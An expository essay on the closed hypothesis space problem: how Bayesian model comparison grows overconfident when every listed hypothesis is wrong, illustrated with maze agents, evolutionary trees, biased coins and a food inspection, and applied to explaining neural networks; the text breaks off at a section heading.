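# Explaining neural networks from a fixed list of hypotheses: the closed hypothesis space problem

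## What it means to rank explanations from a fixed list

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. To find out why it rejected a loan application or gave a user bad advice, people have to work backwards from its behavior and weights. In practice, they list candidate explanations and judge which the evidence best supports.

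The closed hypothesis space problem arises at this step. In statistics, a hypothesis is a candidate explanation precise enough to determine how probable each possible observation would be if it were true. A closed hypothesis space is a fixed list of hypotheses that the investigator treats as containing the true one. Comparing them can only identify the best hypothesis on the list, so if the true one is missing, a false one still ranks first, sometimes by so wide a margin that it looks certain. Statisticians knew about this problem long before large neural networks existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

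### Bayes' rule and its denominator

Suppose the list has n hypotheses, H₁ to Hₙ. Each has a prior probability, P(Hᵢ), which records how plausible the investigator found it before seeing the data D. Each also gives the data some probability, P(D | Hᵢ), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(D | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(D | Hₙ) P(Hₙ)]

The left-hand side is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. The numerator on the right concerns one hypothesis only. The denominator concerns the whole list, and the assumption that the list is complete enters there. Strictly, the denominator ought to be P(D), the overall probability of the data. The sum equals P(D) only if exactly one hypothesis on the list has to be true. If other explanations are possible, the sum omits their share, and dividing by it anyway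 amounts to giving everything off the list a prior of zero. (A later section, on a food inspection, deals with the catch-all, an extra hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true.)

Every posterior has the same denominator, which cancels when the investigator divides one posterior by another. The ratio of two posteriors is therefore the ratio of the likelihoods times the ratio of the priors, whatever else is on the list. An investigator who has left out the right hypothesis can still rank the remaining ones correctly, but their posteriors will all be too high by the same factor, because they add up to one when they should add up to less.

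In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), a paper on fitting curves to noisy data, MacKay deliberately omitted the denominator from the rule for comparing models because modelers do not start with a completely defined list. They may invent new models after the data arrive, for example because the first ones turn out to be inadequate. MacKay also cited Richard Cox's proof that consistent reasoning "in a closed hypothesis space" can take the form of probabilities. That guarantee applies within the list, and Bayes' rule does not include a procedure for drawing it up.

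### Eighteen left turns

In an invented example, an agent (a program that moves through mazes) reaches one junction in each of 20 mazes and turns left in 18 of them. An investigator has two hypotheses, A and B, which she initially finds equally plausible. Under A, the agent has a 30% chance of turning left at each junction, and under B, a 50% chance. Under both, each turn is independent of the others.

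B gives the observed sequence of turns a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A gives it 0.3¹⁸ × 0.7², or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The likelihood ratio is about 5,000 to 1 in favor of B, so with equal priors B has a posterior of 0.9998.

Now forget A and ask how well B does by itself. Twenty turns can come out in 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely under B. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 left turns, 20 have 19 and one has 20, so the probability of 18 or more is 211 in 1,048,576, or 0.0002. The investigator is 99.98% sure of a hypothesis that makes her own data a one-in-5,000 fluke. (That 5,000 turns up twice is an accident of the numbers.)

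The posterior does not show this misfit. Had the agent turned left in 50 of 100 mazes, the likelihood ratio would have been about 6,100 to 1 and B's posterior would again have been 0.9998, but B would have fitted the data as well as any fixed rate could. The raw likelihood does not show it either, since B gives every sequence of 20 turns the same probability, whether it has 10 left turns or 18. To detect the misfit, the investigator has to choose a feature of the data, here the number of left turns, and calculate how often B would produce a value as extreme as the one observed.

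A ranking measures how well a hypothesis does against its listed rivals (relative fit) but does not measure how well it fits the data (absolute fit). Alston, Kuhnert and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model Comparison*, describe this as the difference between learning which model is true and learning which model to prefer. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, call the separate task of checking whether a model is adequate "model criticism", and warn that the Bayesian framework alone does not guarantee it.

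Suppose the investigator runs the check, sees the problem and adds a hypothesis C, under which the agent turns left 90% of the time. The figures below assume equal priors throughout.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the observed sequence | Posterior, list of A and B | Posterior, list of A, B and C | Probability of 18 or more left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30% left) | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000004 |
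| B (50% left) | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| C (90% left) | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | not on the list | 0.9994 | 0.68 |

B is still 5,000 times as probable as A, but its posterior has fallen from near certainty to less than one in a thousand without any new observations. Even if the investigator had started with odds of a thousand to one against C instead of equal priors, C's posterior would still have been about 0.76.

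The physicist E. T. Jaynes told a similar story in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of the textbook *Probability Theory*. An imaginary reasoning robot considers only two kinds of batch, one with a third of its widgets defective and one with a sixth, and starts with odds of ten to one on the better batch. It then tests 50 widgets, and all are defective. Each defective widget doubles the odds on the worse batch, so the robot ends up with odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1 that a third of the widgets are defective. No sensible person would accept that conclusion after seeing 50 defective widgets out of 50. Jaynes fixes this by adding a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million, that the machine has broken down and 99% of its output is defective. For the first few widgets this makes no difference. The odds on the one-third batch rise to about ten to one after seven defective widgets and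 then fall, and after eleven the broken machine is more likely than not.

Jaynes thought it would be dangerous for the robot to start doubting, on its own, what people told it, in ways they could not control. Whoever sets up the problem therefore has to supply the extra hypothesis. That is reasonable for widgets, where a broken machine is easy to think of, but it is much less reassuring when nobody has thought of the missing explanation.

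Good absolute fit doesn't settle the matter either, for two reasons. First, anyone can construct a perfect fit after seeing the data. The hypothesis that the agent was bound to make exactly these 20 turns gives the data a probability of one. MacKay discusses this "Sure Thing" hypothesis, a joke of Jaynes's, and answers that it must share the prior with an immense class of similar hypotheses. In the maze case there are 1,048,576 of them, one for each sequence of turns, and splitting the prior evenly among them exactly cancels the advantage over B.

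The other reason is that a check only catches misfit in the feature it examines. Suppose the exit was on the left in the 18 mazes where the agent went left, and on the right in the other two. A hypothesis D, that the agent heads for the exit and succeeds 95% of the time, gives the 20 turns a probability of 0.36, about 240 times what C gives them. C passed the test on the number of left turns comfortably because it has the right rate, but counting left turns could not reveal that C is wrong about why the agent makes them.

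### Three situations, and what a probability means in each

What a posterior can mean depends on what the investigator believes about the list. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, distinguished three situations, with M standing for the set of models under comparison. (Their models are the hypotheses of the discussion so far.)

In the M-closed situation, the true model is on the list, but the investigator doesn't know which one it is. A model's probability is then the probability that it generated the data. Vehtari and Ojanen consider such situations rare and give the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidates produced the observations. They say that people who act as if the list were complete still often do well, since averaging all the models' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, has a good record. That is a fair defense of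 the practice for forecasting, but explanation has a different standard, and a good averaged forecast is no reason to believe the 0.9998 probability assigned to one of the models.

In the M-complete situation (many authors write M-completed), the true model is not on the list, but the investigator has a fuller reference model that she trusts and can judge the list by. She might still want a shorter model because it is easier to use or explain. *Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) restates Bernardo and Smith's view that putting probabilities on the listed models makes no sense here. The investigator does not believe any of them, but she can measure how far each one's predictions are from those of the reference. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another and is zero only when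 the two agree. If she trusts a detailed simulation in which the agent turns left 90% of the time, then B is 0.53 bits per turn away from it and A is 1.15 bits away. B still beats A, but because zero would mean a perfect match, she can also see that B does not match the reference. These comparisons depend entirely on the reference, and Vehtari and Ojanen stress that a poor one leads to poor comparisons.

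In the M-open situation, the list contains no true model and investigators have no reference to judge it by, "perhaps because we lack the time or competence to provide it", as Gutiérrez-Peña's slides put it. They therefore rely on the data. In cross-validation, for instance, they fit each model to part of the data and score its predictions on the rest. They may still attach numbers to the models, but as mixing weights chosen so that the combined forecast does well. In a 2018 blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari recommended a method of this kind and warned that methods built for the M-closed case will, given enough data, put all the weight on the nearest wrong model.

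A reader of that post asked what a prior over models could mean if all of them are wrong. The reply was that such a prior did seem strange but was mathematically possible. Another commenter proposed reading the probability as how well a model's expected behavior agrees with reality, relative to the other models thought up so far. This reading is workable and explains why the probabilities change when the list grows, but it no longer implies that the top-ranked model is probably true.

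M-complete and M-open are both cases of misspecification, where no hypothesis on the list matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, treats this as normal in applied work and adds that even some very complex models are misspecified. The boundary between M-complete and M-open can shift. Vehtari describes starting with no trust in any model, checking them, and then trusting one enough to use it as the reference for the others.

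### Where the explainer of a network stands

Bernardo and Smith wrote for statisticians. Applying their distinction to neural networks is an argument by analogy, and a reader can reject the analogy without rejecting the statistics.

Unlike most scientists, an investigator who has a neural network's weights can run the system she studies on any input and record its exact output. For claims about input-output behavior, the network itself is therefore a full reference, and a better one than the statistician's, which is only a trusted belief about the system. Her situation resembles the M-complete case. It isn't M-closed, because the candidate explanations are short and readable and the network is neither. The only description certain to be correct is the complete list of weights, which explains nothing to a human reader.

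Some researchers already use the network this way. Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain networks through their internal causal workings. One of their tests is to replace part of a network's computation with the proposed explanation and see whether performance suffers. This measures the explanation's absolute fit, without needing a rival hypothesis. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as an example of a faithful explanation, and notes that some other explanations noticeably change the model's performance when researchers patch them in.

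More than one explanation can pass such a test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits (subsets of a network) reproduced the same behavior, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states. The paper also describes a common strategy that starts with a list of candidate algorithms and then searches the network for where each might be implemented. An investigator using this strategy can check every algorithm on her list against the network and still learn nothing about the ones she left off.

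Claims about goals are harder to check. Suppose the maze agent is a network whose weights the investigator has. "It heads for the exit" and "it likes turning left" agree on 18 of the 20 mazes. She can run a counterfactual test, in which she changes one part of the situation, here by building a new maze with the exit on the right, and measures how the agent's behavior changes. But none of the weights is labeled "goal", and she has no fuller, trusted account of the agent's goal to compare her two candidates against. Perhaps it heads for the brightest corner, and the exits happened to be well lit. For claims about goals, the explainer's position therefore resembles M-open.

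One could argue that a goal is nothing more than behavior. "It heads for the exit" would then be shorthand for many predictions about what the agent would do in different mazes, and we could test each one by running the network. But this only tests the inputs somebody thinks to run, and leaves open what the network would do on the rest. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 fragments each. Nobody can run them all or say in advance which ones users will send.

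Vehtari and Ojanen describe a close parallel in statistics. An investigator can take the M-closed or M-complete view of outputs given inputs while taking the M-open view of the inputs. They add that people often treat inputs as open because their distribution is usually harder to model. The investigator uses the reference to compute a candidate model's expected score for each input, then averages those scores over the available inputs. With a network, the expected score for each input can be exact, but the average is only as good as the sample of inputs.

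How much an investigator learns from watching a network behave well depends on what she is looking for. In Vehtari's blog post, a doctor who has examined hundreds of people and found none with a rare disease still knows little about how far the true rate is from zero. If one person in a hundred has the disease, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 patients will all be healthy. An investigator who has watched a network behave well on 300 prompts is in the same position, or a worse one if the prompts that matter are unlike any she tried.

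## Evolutionary trees: near certainty about one of several wrong models

Biologists who reconstruct how species are related have to work from a list of candidate trees. A tree is a diagram in which an ancestral lineage splits in two and its branches keep splitting until they reach today's species. The data are DNA or protein sequences from each species, lined up in columns (sites) so that each site holds the matching letter from every species. To calculate the probability of the data, biologists need both a tree and an evolutionary model, which describes how letters change along the branches. Each hypothesis is therefore a tree combined with an evolutionary model.

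Biologists began comparing trees by Bayes' rule in the 1990s, and the probabilities were very high from the start. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, recall that the first such calculation covered five species of great apes and 739 sites. The most probable tree was biologically reasonable, but its posterior probability was 0.9999, which they call "uncomfortably high". Over the next two decades, biologists applied the method to thousands of datasets. So many groupings of species had a probability of 100% that biologists commonly reported only the probabilities below that.

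A posterior of 100% is unremarkable if the data are good enough. But biologists sometimes got very high probabilities for trees that contradicted each other. The tree could change with the evolutionary model, the choice of species, or whether they analyzed a protein or the DNA that encodes it. Contradictory trees can't all be right, so some of that certainty was false, even though nobody knew the true tree.

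Other methods gave less confident answers. One is the bootstrap, in which biologists draw sites at random from their data, with repeats, rebuild the tree from each sample and count how often each grouping appears. In *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found that on real protein sequences the posterior probability reached 100% for groupings that appeared in only about 80% of bootstrap samples.

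One suspected cause of the extreme posteriors was the assumption that sites evolve independently. If sites change together, a thousand of them carry less information than the analysis assumes. Yang and Zhu object that the problem should then be worst in protein-coding genes, since noncoding sites are less likely to depend on each other, but noncoding DNA gives more extreme posteriors. They looked for the cause in the comparison of wrong models itself.

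### Where the posterior goes when every model is wrong

The previous section used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model is from a reference. Its formula also shows what a large dataset does to a list of wrong models. If g is the true distribution and f the model's, then

D(g, f) = Σ g(x) log₂ [g(x) / f(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. This is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's. For a fair coin and a model that puts the chance of heads at 0.6, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.029 bits per toss.

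When observations are independent, a model's log likelihood is a sum with one term for each observation. Each new observation therefore shifts the log odds between two models, on average, by the difference between their divergences, however good or bad the two models are. A difference of 0.01 bits adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 observations, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, and to 100 bits over 10,000 observations, or odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

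Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values (a parameter is an adjustable number in a model, such as the coin's chance of heads). The set may contain more than one value, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down within it. For smooth models with a single value closest to the truth, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior becomes an ever narrower bell curve around that value, even if the value is far from the truth.

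The width of the bell curve can also be wrong, even when its center is right. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, an investigator estimates an average, assuming the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, her 95% intervals contain the true average only about 49% of the time, however much data she collects. If the real figure is one third, they almost always contain it.

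White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, give a case where the center is wrong as well. They generate noisy points from a sine wave and fit a straight line. The range of plausible lines is wide with 15 points but narrows to a thin band with 250, and much of the sine wave lies outside that band. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally doesn't correct a wrong model. Scientists don't usually become surer of a model as evidence against it accumulates. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, give the example of the universe's expansion rate, which measurements show to be different from what the standard cosmological model predicts. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists surer of the model.

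"Closest" here means closest as measured by the divergence, which heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something that then happens. Jewson notes that removing one outlying observation can therefore greatly change the result.

The posterior may not even converge to the closest model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to points scattered around a flat line. Half of the points had random noise and the other half lay exactly at the origin, but every model on the list assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was on the list, was the closest model and had a substantial prior. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly. This happened because Bayesian prediction averages over the listed curves, and an average of many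 wrong curves can give the data a higher probability than any single curve does. Theorems like Kleijn and van der Vaart's exclude such cases by assumption. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real datasets behave like this one needs further study.

### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu reduce the tree problem to a coin. The coin is fair, but the list has only two hypotheses, a chance of heads of 0.4 and a chance of 0.6, each with a prior of one half. Both have a divergence of 0.029 bits, so they are equally wrong. After x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds are

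P(0.4 | data) / P(0.6 | data) = (0.4/0.6)^(2x − n)

The exponent 2x − n is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each surplus head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each surplus tail does the same for 0.4. A surplus of 12 gives odds of 130 to 1.

As the tosses accumulate, the posteriors usually move toward certainty in one model, although a fair coin favors neither and most people would want the answer to approach 50:50. Both posteriors stay between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of n/2, a window of eleven outcomes. That window stays the same size as n grows, but the typical distance from n/2 grows with the square root of n, from about 16 heads for 1,000 tosses to 500 for a million. Yang and Zhu calculate that both posteriors fall between 1% and 99% in 27.2% of datasets with 1,000 tosses and in 0.88% of those with a million. In the other 99.12% of million-toss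 datasets, the investigator is more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis, and chance determines which one.

This matters for neural networks because data about them are so easy to collect. An investigator who can run a network on a million inputs overnight will almost always get a posterior that strongly favors one of her two explanations, even if the inputs provide no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

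Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also replace 0.4 with 0.42. The 0.42 model is less wrong than the 0.6 model, with a divergence of 0.019 bits, so its posterior must approach 100% as the number of tosses grows. If exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the odds are about 1,700 to 1 in its favor. But each tail changed to a head roughly halves those odds, and at 517 heads the posterior of the worse model passes 99%. A fair coin gives 517 or more heads in 14.8% of datasets of this size. The chance of such strong support for the worse model is above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

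This happens only when the two models are wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compare 0.4 with 0.42, which are both too low, the comparison favors the better one without any such reversals.

### Good, bad and ugly

Yang and Zhu sort comparisons of equally right or equally wrong models by what the posterior does in very large datasets.

They call the behavior good when the posterior settles on one sensible value. This requires models that are identical or overlap, and few scientific disputes are between such models. Suppose a coin is fair and the hypotheses are "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6" and "it is anywhere between 0 and 1", with all values in each range equally likely beforehand. The posterior of the narrower hypothesis then settles at 5/6.

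In the bad case, the posterior varies randomly from one dataset to the next, even when each dataset is enormous. For example, a balance may be accurate while the two hypotheses are that it reads too low by some unknown amount and that it reads too high. The best-fitting bias under both is zero, where they make the same predictions. If the investigator has the size of the measurement errors right, the posterior probability of either hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If she thinks the balance is more precise than it is, values near 0 and 1 become the most common. She can still discover that the balance is roughly accurate if she also looks at the estimated bias, which is close to zero whichever hypothesis the posterior favors.

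The two biased coins are an example of the worrying case, in which each model's posterior probability goes to 0 in half of the datasets and to 1 in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong but still make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values, so it can happen even when the models have adjustable parameters.

### Simulated trees with a known answer

To see which behavior applies to trees, Yang and Zhu simulated sequences from a star tree, in which all the species split at once. They compared only the three binary trees, in which lineages split two at a time. No binary tree is better than the others, so most biologists would like each to get a third of the probability.

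The behavior was bad with three species, a constant rate of evolution over time and the correct evolutionary model. The best-fitting internal branch, which separates the two splits, had length zero in each of the three binary trees. All three therefore became the star tree, yet the posteriors still scattered. Earlier studies of the star tree had looked only at this case.

Yang and Zhu also ran a simulation that they consider closer to real work, with four species and no assumption of a constant rate over time. They let some sites evolve faster than others when generating the data, but analyzed the data as if all sites evolved at the same speed. The best-fitting internal branch was now about 0.01 changes per site in each binary tree, although no such branch existed. The three trees therefore made different predictions and were equally wrong. One of the three had a posterior probability above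 99% in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

A biologist could object that real species seldom split all at once, so the true tree is normally on the list. To test this case, Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets of each size from a binary tree with a very short internal branch. They kept the same mistake about the speed of the sites and counted how often the analysis went badly wrong.

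| Number of sites | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made the analysis worse. The article *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, which introduced a 2008 journal issue, had already described the general pattern of confidence increasing faster than accuracy.

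This simulation also shows that a list can contain every possible tree and still omit the true hypothesis. Each hypothesis combines a tree with a model of how sequences change, and the model was wrong in all of them. Biologists with real data have the same problem whenever their model is too simple, and Yang and Zhu think it always is.

### The same pattern in economics and neuroscience

This problem is not limited to evolutionary trees. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed two well-known studies, using the bootstrap to check whether the same model would have won on slightly different data.

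The economics study compared nine versions of a model of the whole economy, of the type that central banks use for forecasting and policy. One version had a posterior of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled datasets, one version had a posterior above 0.99, but that version varied among five of the nine. They also noticed that the economists who ran the original study kept using their base version, whose posterior was 0.01, so the economists apparently did not take the posteriors very seriously either.

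The neuroscience study used brain scans to ask where the signal enters a network of three regions when a person hears intelligible speech. One region had a posterior probability of 1.00, to two decimals. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people in the study, some of the samples gave conclusive evidence for a different region. Only a narrow band of weak or inconclusive results separated strong support for one region from strong support for the other.

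They then worked out what makes the odds between two linear regression models (which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of others) swing so much from sample to sample. The swings are larger when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate how variable the data are. Statisticians often recommend comparing widely different models, as in the first condition, to cover the possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues agree, provided there are enough models to fill the space between them. False confidence is very likely when the list has only a few such models, as it does when an investigator compares two or three sharply different accounts of a network's behavior.

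### Checking the coin against its own models

A simple check of each model's predictions against the data can show that both coin models are wrong, which the posterior odds cannot. Suppose the coin comes up heads 506 times in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. By the formula above, the 0.6 model has a posterior of 0.992. But it predicts about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the observed count is 6.1 standard deviations too low. A coin with a 60% chance of heads would give 506 or fewer about once in a billion datasets. The 0.4 model fits even worse, with the count 6.8 standard deviations too high, so the check rejects both models. With exactly 500 heads, both predictions would be off by 6.5 standard deviations and the posterior would be split evenly.

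The general version is the posterior predictive check. The investigator draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size from it, and repeats this many times. She then picks a test statistic, a number that summarizes a dataset, and checks whether its value for the real data is typical of the simulations. Biologists already use such checks widely to test evolutionary models. They could also use the statistician David Cox's older test, which tries to reject each model in turn. Yang and Zhu expect it to reject every model in the ugly cases. Biologists have rarely used it, apparently because there are so many trees and each needs its own simulations.

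Whether the investigator notices the poor fit depends on the statistic she chooses. With exactly 500 heads, each model has a posterior of one half, so half of the simulated datasets have around 400 heads and half around 600. If she calculates the share of simulations with 500 heads or fewer, she gets one half, which looks like a perfect fit even though hardly any simulation comes near 500. She would see the problem at once if she instead measured each simulation's distance from 500 or checked each model separately.

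A model often fits in most respects and fails in a few. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* describes an analysis that dates the splits between lineages of horseflies. The estimated trees differed slightly from trees simulated from the fitted model in two measures of shape, the ratio of outer to inner branch length and a measure that reflects whether splits come early or late. Estimates of the substitution rates and clock rate showed no problem, so checking only those would not have revealed anything wrong with the assumptions about how lineages split.

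Another difficulty is that the investigator usually fits the model and tests it on the same data. Suppose her only model is a coin whose chance of heads can take any value. After 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, she estimates a chance of about 0.506, simulates from that, and finds that about 506 heads is typical. The same would happen with any number of heads, so the check can't fail. In less extreme cases, reusing the data makes posterior predictive checks conservative, meaning that they reject models too rarely. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies, such as recalibrating the check by repeating the whole analysis on simulated datasets, or testing the model on data that wasn't used to fit it.

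Held-out data also allow a direct test of prediction. A common score is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each new observation, where lower is better. On 1,000 fresh tosses with 500 heads, the 0.6 model scores 1.029 bits per toss. This score is hard to interpret alone, because nobody knows what the true process would score. But if the chance of heads really were 0.6, the model's average would be about 0.971. The observed score is worse than that by about 6.5 standard deviations, again, and the investigator found this without a rival model.

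Holding data back is not always practical. In the application that interests Liu and colleagues, the observations depend heavily on each other, so it is hard to set aside a part that gives an independent test, and each round of fitting takes a lot of computation.

### Comparing two posteriors

Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no held-out data and no list of rival models. It builds on the prediction-oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues, which changes the purpose of the weights on the hypotheses.

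The ordinary posterior is the set of weights that does best on a score with two parts. One part measures how far the weights have moved from the prior. The other is the weighted average of the hypotheses' log-probabilities for the data. With enough data the second part dominates, and because it is an average, it is highest when all the weight is on the single best hypothesis. The prediction-oriented version averages the hypotheses' probabilities for each observation before taking the logarithm. The score then measures how well the combined forecast does, so a mixture can score better than any single hypothesis in it.

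With 506 heads in 1,000, the prediction-oriented weight on the 0.6 model is about 0.53, while its ordinary posterior probability is 0.992. A mixture with the prediction-oriented weights gives heads a probability of about 0.506, matching the observed frequency. If one of the listed models had been true, both sets of weights would have converged on it as the data grew, so a lasting disagreement between them is a sign of misspecification.

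Liu and colleagues turned this into a formal test and tried it on simple simulated regressions, where it detected the wrong models. The test became more powerful with more data and less powerful with more parameters. Their main case study is a simulated seismic survey in which sixteen sensors send waves to one another through a patch of ground. The analysis uses 256 travel times to estimate the wave speed in each of 441 grid cells. The formal test would have taken too long here, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps looked almost identical when the analysis used the correct sensor positions, but clearly differed when it used wrong ones. In that case, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. It was less certain than the other posterior in the middle of the region, which Liu and colleagues found curious.

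The comparison can fail to reveal that every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.7 and the list is still 0.4 and 0.6. No mixture of the two gives heads a probability above 0.6, so both posteriors put all their weight on 0.6 and agree, even though counting heads would expose the error. As Liu and colleagues state, the method works only if some mixture of the wrong hypotheses predicts better than the best of them alone.

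### Weaker evidence, better weights and a longer list

If wrong models make the posterior too confident, one response is to weaken the evidence. In a tempered posterior, the investigator raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower powers give the data less influence, down to none at 0. With 506 heads, a power of 0.4 lowers the posterior probability of the 0.6 model from 0.992 to about 0.88, and a power of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.62.

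Grünwald and van Ommen use the data to choose the power, with a method they call Safe Bayes. In one of their curve-fitting examples, it selected a power of about 0.4, and the predictions became much better. Jewson reviews other methods, such as choosing the power so that 95% intervals contain the target value in 95% of repeated samples, but adds that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

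A related method, coarsening, requires only that the model produce data similar to the real data. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tests it by fitting symmetrical clusters to data with two lopsided ones. Coarsening worked well when both clusters were equally lopsided, but when one was more lopsided than the other, it overfitted the more lopsided cluster.

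A fixed power also only delays the problem. At a power of 0.1, a million tosses of the fair coin behave like 10,000 tosses at a power of 1, so about 91% of datasets still end with a posterior above 99% for one of the two false models. White and colleagues likewise note that this whole family of methods may not stop the posterior from narrowing around a wrong answer as data accumulate.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, try to measure the uncertainty directly. They treat each observation's log-likelihood under each model as a piece of data and estimate the average difference between models, with a margin of error. For the coin with 506 heads, the 0.6 model's average advantage over the 0.4 model is 0.007 bits per toss, with a standard error of 0.018. This is no evidence that either model fits better, and it is a far better summary than a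 posterior of 0.992. However, the method estimates each model's divergence from the truth plus an unknown constant that is the same for all models. The constant cancels when the investigator compares two models, so she learns how much closer one is to the truth than the other, but not how far away they both are.

Stacking replaces the models' probabilities with the mixing weights mentioned in the previous section, chosen so that the combined forecast does well on held-out data. For the fair coin, the weights come out near one half each and, unlike the ordinary posterior, stay there as the tosses accumulate. The combined forecast is then essentially perfect, but it is still false as an explanation. Read literally, the weights describe a process that picks a 40% coin or a 60% coin at random before each toss, when there is only one fair coin. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, stacking puts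 all the weight on 0.6, and the forecast is wrong as well.

None of these methods can put 0.5 on the list. If the investigator adds it herself, the same 506 heads favor it over 0.6 by about 64 million to 1, without any tempering or reweighting. For trees, the equivalent is to give the star tree some prior probability. Yang and Zhu report that this resolves the star-tree paradox, but the star tree may be biologically implausible and the results depend heavily on how much prior probability it gets. Adding the star tree also leaves the evolutionary model as wrong as before. Yang and Zhu accept that one could legitimately blame the user for leaving the truth off the list, but they reply that biologists have spent three decades developing more sophisticated evolutionary models, and that a method so sensitive to the remaining errors is undesirable.

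## A food inspection: leaving room for an explanation nobody has thought of

In the coin example, the missing hypothesis was easy to name. More often, an investigator suspects that her list is incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. Statisticians and philosophers have long argued about whether she can set aside some probability for an explanation she hasn't thought of, and what she should do once she thinks of it.

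In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and checks each for salmonella with a test strip. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen is careful, meaning it takes the legally required precautions, and that it is careless. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She trusts the strips completely, and all five turn positive.

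A careful kitchen would produce five positives with a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, and a careless one with a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. With equal priors, the odds are 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen, the best explanation on the list, would produce this result in only about one inspection in 3,000. The inspector begins to wonder whether her strips were contaminated, in which case they would turn positive on anything and the result would have a probability of 1. If she finds all three hypotheses equally plausible, the odds are 3,125 to 1 for contaminated strips over a careless kitchen.

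Wenmackers and Romeijn calculate the odds only for equal priors, which are high for such an unusual accident. A much smaller prior would still favor contaminated strips. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 0.001 and a careless kitchen 0.5, the odds are (0.001 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.00032), or about 6 to 1 in favor of the strips. The odds fall to 1 to 1 when the prior for the strips is about one in 6,000.

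Her new list may be incomplete too. She has assumed that dishes become infected independently, but all five may have come with the same sauce. Suppose she gives a prior of 0.05 to a careless kitchen that puts one sauce on everything, with a 20% chance that the sauce is infected. The prior times the likelihood is then 0.01, ten times the figure for the strips, so a careless kitchen is again the best explanation, this time because of the shared sauce.

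### "Something else"

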